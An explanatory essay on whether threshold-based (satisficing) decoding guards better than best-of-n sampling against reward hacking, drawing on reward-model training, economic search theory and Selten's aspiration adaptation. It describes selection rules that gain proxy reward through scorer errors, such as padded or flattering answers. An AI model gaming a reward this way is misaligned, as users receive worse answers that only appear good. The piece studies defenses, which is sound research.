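# Aspiration thresholds versus reward maximization as a defense against reward hacking at inference

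## Reward models, best-of-n and the threshold alternative

A large language model writes by sampling, which means it assigns probabilities to possible continuations and picks among them partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, some better than others. Best-of-n sampling uses this variation without retraining the model. Developers draw several answers to one prompt, score each with a second model, called the reward model, and return the one with the highest score. This is one of the simplest ways to use extra computing power at inference, when the model is in use and no longer learning.

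A reward model only estimates quality, so a rule that always takes the highest score will sometimes take an answer whose score is high because the estimate is wrong. A possible remedy is to keep the same reward model but draw answers one at a time and return the first that scores above a threshold. Herbert Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing" in the 1950s, and the economist Reinhard Selten later worked on how people adjust the level they aim for. Whether it also protects a language model against errors in its reward model is a separate question.

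### How a reward model learns

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimize the language model against that reward model. Best-of-n applies the reward model directly to the answers of a finished model, which is called the base model before any selection.

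The training data are comparisons. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual procedure: the language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. The reward model R assigns a number to each answer, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those numbers to the annotator's choice:

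P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts R to minimize the average of −log P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. The value of −log P is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by two points.

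The resulting scores deserve trust mainly near the answers that annotators compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)

 explains why: annotators judge answers from one distribution, and optimization then favours styles, lengths or loopholes that were rare in it, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the reward model may go on adding points for length well past the point where length helps.

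Ackermann and colleagues study this drift during training, when the language model itself changes. At inference the base model stays fixed and every candidate is an ordinary draw from it, but the returned answer is still unusual because the rule picked it for its score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's error as the average squared gap between its score and the true reward over the base model's own answers. This average can be small even when the reward model badly misjudges rare answers. Suppose it overrates one answer in a thousand by five points and scores all the others perfectly. Its mean squared error is only 0.025, but picking the highest-scoring answer from a large enough batch will tend to select the overrated one.

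Comparison data also don't fix the zero point of the reward scale, which matters more for thresholds than for best-of-n. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, states formally that the data identify the scores only up to an additive constant. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, that constant can also differ between prompts, so the comparisons don't put scores for a cooking question and a legal question on the same scale.

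Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, draw the practical consequence. A comparison reveals which of two answers is better, and both may be bad. The winner among n candidates may then be the least bad of a poor lot, and its score will not give this away. (Their own remedy is to let annotators reject every answer on offer.)

### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the imperfect reward model's score, which the selection rule uses. The gold reward is a better measure of quality, which researchers keep for evaluation only. Careful human judgement is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in its place. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then compute both scores for any answer. *Revisiting scaling laws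 for reward optimization* (2026) also plots gold against proxy reward over a large pool of answers. For mathematics or code, the gold reward can instead be a proof checker or a suite of tests.

The gold reward is still a stand-in. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people intend, and that their design does not capture this second mismatch.

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through errors in the scorer, at the expense of gold reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) gives example answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." A padded version says much the same in a long sentence about "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels. A flattering version opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"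 If the scorer ranks the padded answer above the plain one but readers would not, a selection rule that returns the padded answer gains proxy reward and loses gold reward.

Such disagreements are common. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and compared the models' preferences with the majority vote of three human judges. The two conflicted in about 39% of cases. The training data is part of the cause. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar over-representation of longer answers among those that annotators chose.

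Flattery is harder to detect as reward hacking. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattering answers about as often as people did. A gold reward built from the same human judgements would favour them too, so an experiment using it would record no hacking.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy is hackable if one way of behaving ranks higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. In the paper's example, a householder values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though it achieves half as much. The definition requires only that such a pair of behaviours exist. It doesn't measure how often a particular selection rule will move from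 the better behaviour to the worse one, which is how selection rules differ in practice.

Selection pressure is how strongly a rule favours high scores, and it rises with a larger n or a stricter threshold. Where proxy and gold reward agree on most ordinary answers, some pressure improves both. Overoptimization is the range in which raising the average proxy reward further lowers the average gold reward. Individual cases of reward hacking can occur well before that range begins, while average gold reward is still improving.

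### The two selection rules

Best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n answers independently from the base model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward.

Threshold decoding works through the candidates in order:

1. Set a level for the proxy reward and a maximum number of draws.
2. Draw one answer from the base model and score it.
3. If the score reaches the level, return the answer and stop.
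4. Otherwise draw again, until an answer passes or the draws run out.
5. If no answer has passed, apply a fallback.

Suppose five draws would score 0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 0.7 and 3.6, in that order. Best-of-5 returns the last. A rule that accepts the first answer to score at least 1.5 returns the third and never draws the other two. If the 3.6 belongs to a padded answer that the reward model overrates, the threshold rule avoids it only because of the order of the draws. Had the padded answer come first, the rule would have returned it at once, because a threshold sets a minimum score but no maximum.

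*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyses the threshold rule with no cap on the number of draws, under the name "rewind-and-repeat". The analysis centres on the acceptance rate w, the probability that a single draw clears the threshold on a given prompt. The expected number of draws is 1/w. With w = 0.1, the rule needs ten draws on average, but about one time in eight it needs more than twenty.

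### What the threshold rule leaves open

Best-of-n has one setting. Threshold decoding has several, and two systems that both stop at "good enough" can behave quite differently.

The aspiration level can be a raw score or a percentile of the base model's scores. Raw scores have no fixed zero point. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) found that median rewards varied widely across 100 prompts even with the same model, so a single threshold would be trivial on one prompt and out of reach on another. They use a percentile as their benchmark, normally the 99th. A multiple of the prompt's median would not solve the problem, because it still depends on where zero lies. If the median is negative, for example, 1.25 times the median is lower than the median itself.

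A percentile threshold is comparable across prompts, but it doesn't set an absolute standard for "good enough". If the threshold is the 99th percentile, about one draw in a hundred passes on every prompt, even when the base model produces no acceptable responses. The system also has to estimate the percentile, either from earlier samples or while it draws.

An adaptive threshold changes with the prompt or with experience. *BEACON* (2025) updates its estimate of the score distribution after each draw and decides whether to stop based on the penalty per draw, the best score so far and the number of draws remaining. A higher penalty makes it stop earlier. Other things equal, the threshold falls as fewer draws remain.

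The cap and the fallback determine what happens on hard prompts. If every candidate fails, the system can abstain, or pass the query to a human, as Rho and Lee suggest for customer service. It can also return the highest-scoring candidate, but then threshold decoding with a cap of n becomes best-of-n on those prompts. Abstaining avoids this but leaves some users without an answer. Neither fallback prevents false acceptance, in which the scorer passes an unacceptable answer.

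### Three ways to compare the rules

Which of the two rules ranks higher depends on what the comparison holds equal. Beirami and colleagues get one ranking when they fix the distance from the base model and the opposite ranking when they fix the amount of computation.

An engineer would compare best-of-n with a threshold rule at the same number of draws. Huang and colleagues measure compute this way, counting the answers that a method samples and scores. Best-of-10 always uses ten draws, so its counterpart is a threshold rule that averages ten. A threshold rule capped at ten draws often stops early, so it uses fewer on average.

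Distance from the base model calls for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(y) for the probability that the base model gives answer y, and q(y) for the probability that the selection rule returns it. Then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. For each answer the ratio measures how much more or less likely selection has made it, and the formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over the answers returned. If the rule returns answers exactly as often as the base model does, the result is zero. Suppose the base model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time, and selection makes them equally common. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If selection returned only padded answers, it would be log 10, about 2.3.

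Researchers compare methods at equal KL divergence because a small value suggests that the base model's abilities survive largely intact. The formula contains no reward, so it measures how far the model has shifted but not whether the shift helped. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare how much different methods optimize, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially and a large one may affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

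The comparison that comes closest to addressing reward hacking sets n and the threshold so that both rules reach the same average proxy reward, then checks which has more gold reward. That rule got more of its score from real quality and less from the scorer's errors. Without this control, a lenient threshold can look safe only because it selects weakly, and best-of-n with a smaller n might have been just as safe.

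## What economic search theory says about stopping thresholds

Since the 1960s, economists have studied when to stop searching, mostly with shoppers and job seekers in mind. In several of their models, the best rule is to take the first offer above a fixed level, as threshold decoding does. The searcher in these models chooses the level that maximizes reward after search costs.

### From a fixed sample to a reservation value

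*The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) starts from the observation that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. A buyer can collect several quotes and take the lowest, but each further quote helps less. If half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, the buyer pays $2.50 on average with one quote, $2.25 with two and about $2.13 with three. Stigler's buyer is using best-of-n, increasing n until the expected saving from one more seller no longer covers the cost of the visit.

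A fixed plan wastes some visits. A buyer who plans to visit three sellers makes two more trips even if the first seller quotes $2, the lowest possible price. In *Economics of Information and Job Search*, McCall (1970) let the searcher decide after each offer whether to keep searching. The searcher is an unemployed worker who knows the distribution of wages for their skills and pays a fixed cost per offer. The best policy is to accept the first offer that reaches a critical wage, called the reservation wage.

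The same reasoning gives a reservation value for any kind of draw. Suppose the searcher holds an answer worth z and can draw another at cost c. If the new answer is worth x and x is greater than z, the searcher gains x − z. Otherwise they keep the old answer and gain nothing. The reservation value is the z at which the average gain exactly pays for the draw:

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here E stands for the average over all possible draws. The right-hand side falls as z rises, so only one z solves the equation. A searcher should keep drawing until they have an offer above z. They only need to look one draw ahead because, as McMillan and Rothschild (1994) explain in *Search*, a survey of the field, rejecting an offer leaves them facing the same problem as before. An offer that was too low once will still be too low later, so being able to return to it makes no difference.

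The equation also implies that the whole search has an expected net value of z. If w is the acceptance rate, the searcher spends c/w on average, and by the equation the accepted answer is worth z + c/w on average.

Take values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A draw beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The equation becomes (1 − z)²/2 = c, so z = 1 − √(2c). The table compares this threshold with the best fixed sample at two costs. (For evenly spread prices, Stigler found that the lowest of n averages 1/(n + 1), so the highest of n values averages n/(n + 1).)

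| Cost per draw | Rule | Draws | Average value returned | Value minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | First answer worth at least 0.90 | 10 on average | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 0.005 | Best-of-13 | 13 | 0.929 | 0.864 |
| 0.00005 | First answer worth at least 0.99 | 100 on average | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 0.00005 | Best-of-140 | 140 | 0.993 | 0.986 |

### Cheaper draws raise the threshold

The economic case for the threshold rule is that, at both costs, it returns better answers from fewer draws. If the "value" is really a proxy reward, the same advantage means more selection pressure per draw. Best-of-n would need 19 draws to reach an average of 0.95 and 199 to reach 0.995.

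The cost of a draw, c, is measured in units of reward, so an engineer would have to decide how many reward points a given amount of computing is worth. As computing gets cheaper, c falls and the threshold rises, without limit if scores have no upper bound. In the uniform case, a hundredfold fall in c means ten times as many draws. The textbook chapter *13.5 Search* works through the same case for prices and notes that as the cost of searching approaches zero, the buyer holds out for the lowest possible price. With a language model, sampling would likewise continue until it reached the highest score the base model can produce, which is also what best-of-n approaches as n grows. Any protection that a search-cost threshold gives against reward hacking would therefore shrink as hardware improves.

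The equation does avoid one problem with reward-model scores, their arbitrary zero point, because it uses only the difference x − z. Adding ten points to every score on a prompt raises the threshold by ten and leaves the acceptance rate unchanged.

### Pandora's box and the upper tail

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended the rule to options that differ from one another. In the model, Pandora faces closed boxes, each with a cost to open and a known distribution of rewards, and may keep only one reward. Each box has a reservation price, calculated from that box alone. Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Repeated draws from one language model correspond to identical boxes, so only the stopping rule matters.

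Weitzman's example is a firm that needs one of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and will save 240 with probability 20% and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The best plan is still to develop omega first, because the search would end if omega succeeded. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

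The reservation price depends only on rewards above it. Moving probability around below that level doesn't change the price, while spreading rewards out at the top raises it. *BEACON* applies this property to sampling from language models, where a heavier upper tail of scores raises the threshold and lengthens the search. That is sensible if the searcher sees true values, but when the scorer is imperfect, overrated answers collect in the upper tail.

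Suppose 99% of a model's answers get correct scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% are worth only 0.2, but the reward model scores them at 3. Each draw costs 0.005. If the searcher treats every score as correct, the equation becomes 0.01 × (3 − z) = 0.005, and z is 2.5. The rule then rejects every correctly scored answer. It needs 100 draws on average, at a total cost of 0.5, and always returns an answer worth 0.2. Best-of-100 would return an overrated answer 63% of the time. A threshold left at 0.90 would do so only about 9% of the time, so most of the harm comes from recalculating the threshold from faulty scores.

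Weitzman's model also allows for abstention. Pandora starts with a fallback reward that she can collect if no box contains anything better. Similarly, if declining to answer has a known value, a system should decline rather than return an answer worth less. To apply this rule, the system would need scores that put answers and declining on the same scale, which comparisons between answers don't provide.

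### Searching without knowing the distribution

McCall's worker and Weitzman's Pandora are assumed to know the distribution they draw from. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, called this "a very poor assumption" for shoppers, and it is just as poor for a system given a new prompt. McCall had already shown that a worker who overestimates the wages on offer sets the reservation wage too high and stays unemployed too long.

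Rothschild's shopper starts with beliefs about how common each price is and updates them by Bayes' rule after each quote. After a run of high prices, the shopper generally becomes discouraged and accepts prices they would have refused earlier. Within a fixed number of visits, every shopper has either bought or become willing to accept any price. On a hard prompt, such a rule lowers the standard until some answer passes, which applies less selection pressure but may well return a bad answer.

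With learning, the best rule may not be a threshold. Suppose a prompt is either hard, so that every answer is worth 2, or easy, so that half the answers are worth 4 and half are worth 10. Each draw reduces the payoff by 1. A first answer worth 2 shows that the prompt is hard, so the searcher should accept it. A first answer worth 4 shows that the prompt is easy. The next draw has an even chance of adding 6, so the searcher should reject the 4 and draw again. In *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search*, Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak (2014) find the same pattern in a market where shoppers don't know the sellers' costs. For some settings of the model, shoppers accept higher prices and reject lower ones. Rothschild shows that the best rule is still a threshold when the searcher's starting beliefs belong to one convenient family, the Dirichlet distributions, but doubts that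 anyone will easily prove much beyond that.

### When the score is only a signal

In Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, opening a box reveals the reward itself. A reward model supplies only an estimate, but Pandora's-box methods for language models, such as that of Kalayci and colleagues, treat the estimate as the reward. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) derives a rule for choosing what to try next. It finds an exact match with Weitzman's rule only when inspection reveals the value, and relies on an approximation when each trial gives a noisy reading.

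Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, analyse a Pandora who sees only a signal when she opens a box. Her decision depends only on the expected reward given that signal, so Weitzman's rule still applies, with expected rewards in place of rewards. For a language model, the searcher should replace each score s with the average true value of answers that get that score, E[v | s], and calculate the threshold from those averages.

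In the example above, a score of 3 has an expected value of 0.2. The threshold drops from 2.5 back to about 0.90, and the rule accepts scores between 0.90 and 1 but rejects a score of 3. A minimum score alone can't do this, because it would also accept the 3.

Scorer errors are often less severe. Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 1, and each extra point of score adds only half a point of true value on average. The true gain from another draw is then half the gain in score, which has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the search cost. At a cost of 0.005, the right threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.86 and the average number of draws from ten to seven. If the scorer carries no information, Sato and Shirakawa's formulas give a reservation value equal to the average reward minus the cost of a draw, so the searcher takes the first answer. For example, if a fifth of answers are worth 1,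 the rest are worth 0 and a draw costs 0.02, the reservation value is 0.18 with a useless scorer and 0.90 with a perfect one.

Search theory's best support for the defense is that the less a scorer reveals about true value, the sooner the search should stop. To calculate how much sooner, the searcher has to know how scores relate to true value. In *Attraction versus Persuasion* (2018), where the boxes choose how much to reveal, the searcher, Pandora, learns before she starts how likely good and bad boxes are to produce each signal. An engineer has to estimate that relationship from answers with gold rewards. The highest scores matter most but are rare. If the reward model overrates one answer in a thousand, a random sample of 10,000 gold-labelled answers will contain only about ten overrated ones. Drawing many answers and labelling the top scorers is more efficient, but the relationship found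 for one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

An engineer with these estimates could also use them with best-of-n. The system would return the candidate with the highest expected value, and an answer that scored 3 would count as 0.2. In the milder example, where the highest score still marks the best candidate, the correction lowers the best fixed sample size from 13 draws to 9. The protection comes from correcting the scores and searching less, and either rule can do both. These models don't imply that a threshold rule would yield more gold reward than best-of-n at the same average proxy reward.

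A satisficing searcher, in Herbert Simon's sense, doesn't estimate what another draw would cost or bring. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". A satisficer's aspiration level has no direct link to the cost of a draw, so cheaper computing need not raise it. But Simon also described aspirations as rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce. He allowed that in the long run this adjustment might lead to the same choices as maximizing net of search costs. If the searcher judges options by a faulty score, overrated answers will make good options look plentiful and raise the aspiration level.

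## Selten's aspiration adaptation and experiments with people

Herbert Simon's rule needs less information than the rules of search theory. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and taking the first satisfactory one. For example, a homeowner who would accept $15,000 for a house also treats every higher offer as satisfactory.

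Simon gives two replies to the objection that a rational seller should care about the difference between $16,000 and $25,000. The first is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This doesn't apply to language models, because a system can keep one answer while it draws another. The second is that if value rises steeply up to some level and then flattens, sorting offers into acceptable and unacceptable is a good approximation. This does apply to language models, because with an imperfect reward model, true quality may well flatten in this way while the score keeps rising.

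Simon also worked out the best acceptance price for each day the house is on the market, and found that the seller would need almost complete information about later offers to calculate it. A seller without that information starts with a high price, watches the offers and gradually adjusts. In 1956 Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a model of foraging (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*).

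If nothing satisfactory turns up, a searcher can lower the aspiration level or look at more options. Simon expected persistent searchers to rely more on the second. In threshold decoding, the corresponding choices are to lower the threshold or draw more answers.

### The rules of aspiration adaptation

Simon left the adjustment vague. Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten turned it into a definite procedure in a German paper of 1962, and Selten gave a more formal version in the 1990s. The procedure is for a decision maker with several goals that have no common scale, such as a firm that wants both profit and market share. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, describes its parts:

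- Each goal has a scale of separate steps. An aspiration level consists of one step for every goal.
- A level is feasible if some plan would reach it on every goal at once. The decision maker doesn't know in advance which levels are feasible but can check any one of them.
- The urgency order ranks the goals by which the decision maker most wants to raise next. It can change from one level to another.
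- The retreat variable is the goal to lower when the current level is not feasible.

If the current level is feasible, the decision maker tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that fails, they try the next most urgent. If the current level is not feasible, they lower the retreat variable one step at a time until they reach a feasible level, then try to move up again. They stop at a feasible level where they can't raise any goal further, and carry out the plan for that level. The next period starts from that level.

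Suppose a firm aims for a profit of 20 and a market share of 10%. Profit is more urgent, and share is the retreat variable. With the same share, a profit of 30 is feasible but 40 is not. The firm then keeps its profit aim at 30 and tries a share of 15%, which is feasible. Neither a profit of 40 nor a share of 20% is feasible from there, so the firm settles on a profit of 30 and a share of 15%.

If the firm had started from an infeasible profit of 20 and share of 25%, it would have lowered the share to 20%. If that level is feasible but a profit of 30 with the same share is not, the firm stops at a profit of 20 and a share of 20%. The theory doesn't rank the two results, because Selten's decision maker has no utility function for comparing them.

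### Why several goals matter

Selten does without utilities and probabilities because he thinks people can't supply consistent ones. Checking a set of preference or probability judgements for consistency is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a generally fast method. Setting aspiration levels is less demanding. In an investment task, for instance, a participant could set the highest default rate the firm should be able to survive, without estimating how likely that rate was.

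Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016) take a similar approach in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*. Their participants set one aspiration for a boom and another for a slump, and an investment is satisficing only if it meets both, regardless of the probability of a slump.

Setting a separate threshold for each goal could help against reward hacking. Suppose one scorer rates an answer's accuracy and another its clarity, each out of ten. If the system adds the scores, an answer with 4 for accuracy and 9 for clarity beats one with 6 for each, by 13 to 12. If each score has to reach 5 instead, only the second answer passes. A high score on the quality that is easier to fake can't make up for a score below the threshold on the other.

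An ordinary reward model lacks this protection because it combines accuracy, clarity, length and tone into a single number. Developers would need a separate scorer for each goal, and an answer that all of them wrongly scored highly would still pass. Selten's upward rule also keeps raising the aspiration levels until nothing higher is feasible, which puts selection pressure on every scorer.

### Do people stop at "good enough"?

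Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, ran the most direct test of Simon's rule. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written out in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out each value took effort. In a version with no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option 38% of the time and lost $3.12 per round on average. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time.

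A final choice doesn't reveal how someone searched, so the researchers ran a second version with 76 students. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid the student for the option selected at that moment. Students therefore had a reason to keep the best option they had found selected throughout, which let the researchers see what that option was when students kept searching and when they stopped.

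For 68 of the 76 students, one-by-one search fitted the record clearly better than random switching. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these students stopped. A fixed stopping value correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with the simpler sums and 78% with the harder ones, compared with 50% by chance. A fixed time limit fitted poorly because students who found a high value early also stopped early.

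The estimated level rose with the number of options, from $9.54 for 10 options to $15.54 for 40 with the simpler sums, and from $6.36 to $10.84 with the harder ones. Search theory predicts the lower levels for harder sums, because examining each option takes more effort. It doesn't predict the effect of the number of options, since the best reservation value in the researchers' model is the same for 10 options as for 40. A decoding system that copied these students would raise its threshold whenever it had a larger budget of draws, which would make it more like best-of-n.

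People still partly satisfice under time pressure. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose quickly from sets of different sizes. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their rule for when to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

People also write threshold rules into software. In *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 41 computer science students to program an agent that shops for a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each store visit cost 15. The best policy is to buy at the first price below 789. None of the students found it, and their programs paid about 5% more than necessary on average.

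About 30 of the 41 programs bought at once if the price was below a set level, and otherwise took the cheapest offer after a set number of stores. This corresponds to threshold decoding with a cap on samples and a best-so-far fallback. Around six used a price threshold alone. Another five always visited a fixed number of stores and bought from the cheapest, which corresponds to best-of-n. Rosenfeld and Kraus interpret the switch to the cheapest offer as Selten's retreat, but it only loosely matches his theory. They acknowledge that the theory concerns goals that people can't combine, whereas total cost here combines price and search in one number.

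### Lowering the level or searching further

Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009), in *Satisficing in sales competition*, studied what people do when their aspirations are out of reach. They assigned 128 students in Jena to markets with two sellers, where demand could be weak, medium or strong. In each of 24 periods, a student chose a quantity to sell, predicted the other seller's quantity and set a profit aspiration, separately for each level of demand. Software then checked whether the chosen quantity would earn the desired profit if the prediction was right.

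In the first 12 periods, students couldn't continue until every aspiration passed. Of 4,608 aspirations, 1,044 failed at the first attempt. Students then revised the aspiration 66% of the time, their own quantity about 17% of the time, and their prediction about 17% of the time. Berninghaus and colleagues point out that lowering an aspiration takes no calculation, while finding a better quantity means thinking through the market again.

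In the last 12 periods, students could ignore the check. More than 60% still ended each period with aspirations that passed, but corrections contributed little to this, because students changed something in only 150 of the 1,368 cases where the software flagged a failure. Students also rarely maximized, as only about 3% of decisions combined the best quantity for the student's own prediction with the highest aspiration it allowed.

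The students also underestimated, on average, how much the other seller would offer, so they overestimated their own profits. An aspiration could therefore pass the check but fail in the market, just as a bad answer can pass a reward model. Students usually aimed below the profit they expected, which left some margin for error. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that the students may have been cautious because the payment rule rewarded aspirations that the actual profit met. The experiment didn't compare such margins with a maximizing rule under the same bad predictions.

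### Several goals in a simulated firm

Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch tested the full theory in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (2012). Participants ran a simulated monopoly and tried to maximize long-term profit. They knew which factors affected which others and where there were delays, but not how large the effects were. In his lecture, Selten explains that participants ran the firm for 50 periods and chose their own goals from measures such as current profit, product quality and brand awareness. They set a level for each goal, and the software showed them whether that combination was feasible and whether they could improve on it.

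Participants settled on more than one goal in 92% of periods, and in 91% in a second experiment where they ran a financial institution exposed to rare crises. Their adjustments largely followed the theory: they tended to raise exactly one goal when their aspiration level was feasible and improvable, lower exactly one when it was infeasible, and move to the next period when it was feasible but not improvable. Selten's measure of success takes the share of observed changes that a theory predicts correctly and subtracts the share of possible changes that it allows, so a theory that allows almost any change can't score well.

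Cutting spending on quality or advertising could raise the firm's current profit but lose it customers later, so current profit was a proxy that participants could exploit at the expense of what they wanted. Those who more often used goals covering profit, quality and brand awareness together tended to earn more over the whole run. The best participant did so in every period and earned more than 94% of the highest possible profit. Selten (2008) reports in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* that participants who kept the same goals also did better. These are correlations, so the cause may be that people who understood the market better chose better goals. If the goals did help, the benefit came from watching several measures, since participants pushed each one as high as they could.

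In the financial experiment, a control group set investments and borrowing directly, without stating any goals. This group took on more and more risk as periods passed without a crisis. The participants who set explicit goals, including the default rates they wanted to survive, kept their exposure steadier. Selten's explanation is that setting goals made them notice that they had learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods. A decoding system that raises its threshold after many good answers could repeat the control group's mistake, because those answers provide little evidence about rare answers that score higher but are overrated.

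These experiments test how people choose, but none gives one group a threshold and another a maximizing rule, corrupts the score both groups rely on, and compares the results. Caplin and colleagues considered whether students examined every option but miscalculated the values, which would resemble a noisy scorer. They rejected this explanation because students almost always switched from lower to higher values. The students lost money by stopping early, and the values they compared were mostly correct.

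### A decoding rule based on Selten's procedure

A language model system has no feasibility check like the one in Selten's experiments. It can only draw answers and see whether one reaches the level. Failure proves little: if one answer in ten would pass, ten draws in a row still miss 35% of the time. The rule therefore needs a patience setting, the number of consecutive misses after which it treats a level as infeasible. With one reward model, and so one goal, it could work as follows:

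1. Set a starting level, a step size and a patience.
2. Draw an answer and score it. If it reaches the level, keep it and raise the level to the next step above its score.
3. If patience runs out with an answer in hand, return that answer.
4. If patience runs out with nothing in hand, lower the level by one step. Return the first answer that reaches the new level, including any from earlier draws. (There is no point in moving up again, because the step above has just failed.) If patience runs out again, lower the level again.

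The table shows this rule applied to eight made-up scores, with steps of 0.5 and a patience of three. One run starts low, at 1.0, and the other high, at 3.0.

| Draw | Score | Low start | High start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Misses 1.0 | Misses 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Passes; level rises to 1.5 | Misses 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | Passes; level rises to 2.0 | Third miss; level falls to 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | Misses 2.0 | Misses 2.5 |
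| 5 | 1.6 | Misses 2.0 | Misses 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | Third miss; returns the 1.9 | Third miss; level falls to 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.3 | | Passes; returns the 2.3 |
| 8 | 3.6 | | |

A fixed threshold of 1.0 would have returned the answer scoring 1.2 after two draws, and best-of-8 would have returned the one scoring 3.6. Both adaptive runs miss the 3.6 only because they stop before drawing it. With a patience of five, the run that starts high would return it, and the run that starts low would keep it and raise the level to 4.0. After that, only an answer with a higher score could replace it.

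### How a rising level becomes best-of-n

The low start is already close to best-of-n, since it returned the highest of the six scores it saw. Without the steps, the match is exact. Suppose the level starts below every possible score, and each answer that beats it becomes the answer in hand and sets the new level. If s is the score of draw t and a is the level after it, then

a(t) = max(a(t − 1), s(t))

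After n draws, the aspiration level equals the highest score so far. The answer kept is the one with that score, which is also the answer that best-of-n returns from the same draws. The two rules therefore have the same average proxy reward, gold reward and KL divergence.

A rule that stops after a run of misses changes the number of draws but still returns the highest scorer among them. Raising its patience, the length of that run, therefore has a similar effect to raising n in best-of-n sampling. The best of m + k independent draws is equally likely to be any of them (ignoring ties), so the chance that k more draws all fail to beat the best of the first m is m/(m + k). After 30 draws, a rule with a patience of three has a 91% chance of stopping without another improvement, compared with 23% for a patience of 100.

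Selten's theory also reduces to maximization when there is only one goal. A feasible level that can't go any higher is then the highest feasible level, so a decision maker who can check feasibility ends up maximizing. The theory differs from maximization because it has several goals and no way to trade one against another, and a single reward score removes both features.

Simon's seller accepts the first satisfactory offer for the house and so avoids the running maximum. Simon describes aspirations as changing over a series of choices, so a good offer can raise the level for the next sale but can't reopen the current one. In decoding, the level would change only between prompts. But raw scores aren't comparable across prompts, so a run of cooking questions with high-scoring answers could raise the level above the score of every answer to a legal question.

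### When the level is out of reach

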